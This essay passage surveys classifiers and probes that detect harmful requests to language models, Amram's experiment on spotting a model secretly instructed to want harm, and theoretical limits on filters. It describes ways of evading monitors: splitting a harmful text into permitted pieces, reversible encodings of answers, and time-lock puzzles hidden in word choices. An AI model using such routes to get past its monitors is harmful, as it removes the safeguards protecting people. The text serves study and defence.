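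Labelling intent consistently is hard, even with detailed instructions. Berlin and Swanda gave people and language models the same long written definitions. For non-violent crime, three people disagreed about intent in 30.1% of conversations, while three models from different companies disagreed in 8.4%. The models may agree on a wrong answer, but they seem able to apply rules too long for a person to keep in mind.

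### Judging the answer together with the question

An answer written as a metaphor can look harmless when read without the prompt. Anthropic found this weakness in its own filters, which had checked prompts and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes their replacement, an exchange classifier that assesses the prompt first, then checks the answer in batches as the model writes it, using the full conversation each time.

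The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old filters, so Anthropic made it the second of two stages. In the final version, a linear probe on the model's hidden states checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier, and the verdict combines both scores. The table compares four systems for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A serious failure is an attack that got substantially detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

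| System | Cost relative to the old filters (%) | Ordinary traffic refused (%) | Serious failures per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 100 | 0.073 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038 | 8.9 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050 | 5.1 |

The final system refused about 5 in 10,000 queries during a month of real traffic. Some of those queries were presumably harmful, so the false alarm rate was even lower. The rates in the last column are much less certain because they come from only 13, 2, 5 and 1 failures. The differences among the last three systems could easily be chance, and the advantage of the exchange classifier over separate filters is also uncertain.

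This is the best evidence that reading a whole exchange is practical, but it is only indirect evidence about implied harm. The classifiers are trained to detect a narrow, well-defined kind of dangerous knowledge, which their training data describes. A villain's opinions would be outside their scope even if they correctly identified the speaker.

Google has built similar probes for its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares them with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier. The probes read only the input. The table gives error rates in per cent for the paper's chosen probe.

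| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| False alarms on harmless security conversations | 11.5 | 19.7 |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash. Using Flash for only the 8% of cases where the probe was unsure gave a lower overall error than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. The multi-turn attacks begin innocently but end in an openly malicious request, so harm that is only implied would probably be harder for both to detect.

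How a probe combines its scores across tokens also affects whether it can detect implied harm. A simple probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99% of harmful requests in very long prompts, because the harmless text lowered the average. Kramár and colleagues therefore score short stretches of text and keep the highest score. Anthropic's training method similarly gives most weight to the tokens that the probe rates most likely to be harmful. This works when the harm is concentrated in one part of the text, but when it is spread thinly over many examples, even the highest score may be low unless the model represents the purpose in one hidden state, as it does for simple tasks just before it answers.

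Another design, *AERIC* (2026), combines a summary of the prompt's hidden states with the hidden states at each step of the answer. It targets implicit harm in dialogue and does not require running the model a second time.

### Thirty harmless answers

The closest test of implied harm comes from Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*. The experiment worked as follows:

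1. Amram told a small Olmo 3 chat model that it secretly wanted to harm the user, but that it had no opportunity here and should act helpful, harmless and honest.
2. The model answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do about a cashier who gives too much change. The same model also answered them without the secret instruction.
3. Filters removed every answer with a telltale word, and every answer that a model judged harmful or distinguishable from an ordinary assistant's.
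4. An Olmo 3 base model read each remaining answer after a description of a secretly harmful assistant, and again after a neutral description. Amram recorded how probable it found the answer each time.
5. He added up the results for 30 answers.

The score for an answer x is

Λ(x) = log P(x | harmful description) − log P(x | neutral description)

Each score is the log of a likelihood ratio, so adding the scores combines them as Bayes' rule would combine independent evidence. With 30 answers, the method had an AUC of 0.94. When Amram showed GPT-4.1 the two possible instructions and asked which one had prompted each answer, its combined judgments had an AUC of 0.48. The chat model that had written the answers scored 0.36, worse than guessing.

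This test closely resembles implied harm because the set of answers reveals the purpose, though no single answer does. It also shows that the evidence can be present even when a capable classifier detects nothing.

Each answer seems to contribute only a little. If the scores are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, 30 answers separate the two sources about 5.5 (√30) times as well as one, so an AUC of 0.94 for 30 answers corresponds to about 0.61 for one. In another test, Amram had the model continue number sequences while secretly loving either owls or trains, and measured an AUC of 0.62 for one sequence and 0.96 for 30. Starting from 0.62, the same calculation predicts 0.95 for 30 sequences.

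So the evidence here adds up across examples. The method might fail if the evidence existed only in the relation between examples, as with the matching red hats. Amram also tried scoring each answer in the context of the others, which could in principle catch such relations, but this worked less well.

Several controls suggest that the method detects more than an unusual prompt. It distinguished the secretly harmful model from one whose secret goal was to become the user's closest friend, with an AUC of 0.88. Qwen2.5, a base model from another family, still reached 0.82 on the main comparison. But the description has to be specific, so someone must think of the harmful purpose before the method can test for it. A generic description of an assistant with a hidden intention but no current opportunity to act on it separated the harmful model from the ordinary one just as well, but it also picked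 out an assistant instructed to love owls. Given 30 answers and six possible instructions, the method identified the right instruction 56% of the time, compared with 17% by chance.

The experiment also differs from implied harm in a prompt because its examples are the model's answers rather than a user's demonstrations. Another difference is that the secret instruction had no visible effect on the model's conduct. In a separate test that gave the model opportunities to do harm, it was no more harmful with the instruction than without it, so a monitor that flagged it would be flagging an assistant that had done nothing wrong.

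Developers could apply the same comparison to a prompt by measuring how much more probable a list of facts is after a description of a particular tyrant than after one of an ordinary person. They would also need to include similar innocent people among the alternatives and set a threshold. Setting the threshold may be difficult because Amram found that the scores generally overstate the evidence.

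### What no filter can do

Better monitors would still face limits that follow from theory. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, start from the fact that people can assemble harmful things from harmless parts. They write a harmful text w as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where each e is a permissible piece and S is the structure that joins them. If a user asks for each piece in a separate conversation and joins them privately, a filter that reads one conversation at a time never has S in front of it. It can prevent this only by blocking pieces that many innocent people also want.

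The argument assumes that the user already knows the structure and which pieces to ask for, which Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. Any forbidden text consists of letters, but a model that supplies the alphabet doesn't reveal the text, because the user would already need to know it to put the letters in order. The risk is greatest when the pieces are hard to produce but easy to join.

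When all the demonstrations are in a single prompt, the model has to infer the structure from that prompt, so a monitor that reads the whole prompt has the same evidence. The limit matters again if the evidence is spread over several conversations or users. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

They also prove a result about filters that read only the answer. Suppose the model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer, and the user may know how to undo it. Then:

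1. Take any text that the filter allows and any text that it forbids.
2. Some reversible transformation turns the forbidden text into the allowed one.
3. The allowed text might therefore be the forbidden one in disguise, and the user might be able to recover it.
4. A filter that must block every disguised form of a forbidden text has to block the allowed text too.

Such a filter must allow everything or nothing. The proof treats every conceivable transformation as possible, however unlikely. In practice, the user usually has to explain the transformation in the prompt, and an exchange classifier reads the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues note that the result doesn't apply to filters that consider both input and output, though their argument about pieces still applies to those filters.

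In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study a filter that can read the whole prompt but has less computation than the model it guards. Their main theorem uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic problem that is quick to set but takes a fixed amount of computation to solve. The sender hides a harmful request behind such a puzzle and encodes both in the seemingly random word choices of an innocent-looking text. Only the model has time to solve the puzzle. If such puzzles exist, a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish these prompts from innocent ones.

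A second theorem covers filters that read both the prompt and the answer, and it holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model. In this theorem's setting, an answer's harm shows only in its consequences in the world, and predicting them would take more computation than any practical filter can do.

Both theorems show that such cases exist, not that they are common. Ball and colleagues design a model that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys them, which an ordinary chat model doesn't do, and they admit that this behaviour is contrived. The first theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals. That assumption doesn't hold for a probe, which reads the results of computation the model has already done. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety, but such filters may still often help.

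For implied harm, this limit probably depends more in practice on the monitor's knowledge than on cryptography. A small monitor with no knowledge of a minor tyrant's biography can't recognise him from ten facts, even if the larger model can. A developer could use a monitor with as much knowledge as the model, which would take more compute, or read the model's hidden states. The first theorem doesn't rule out either option.
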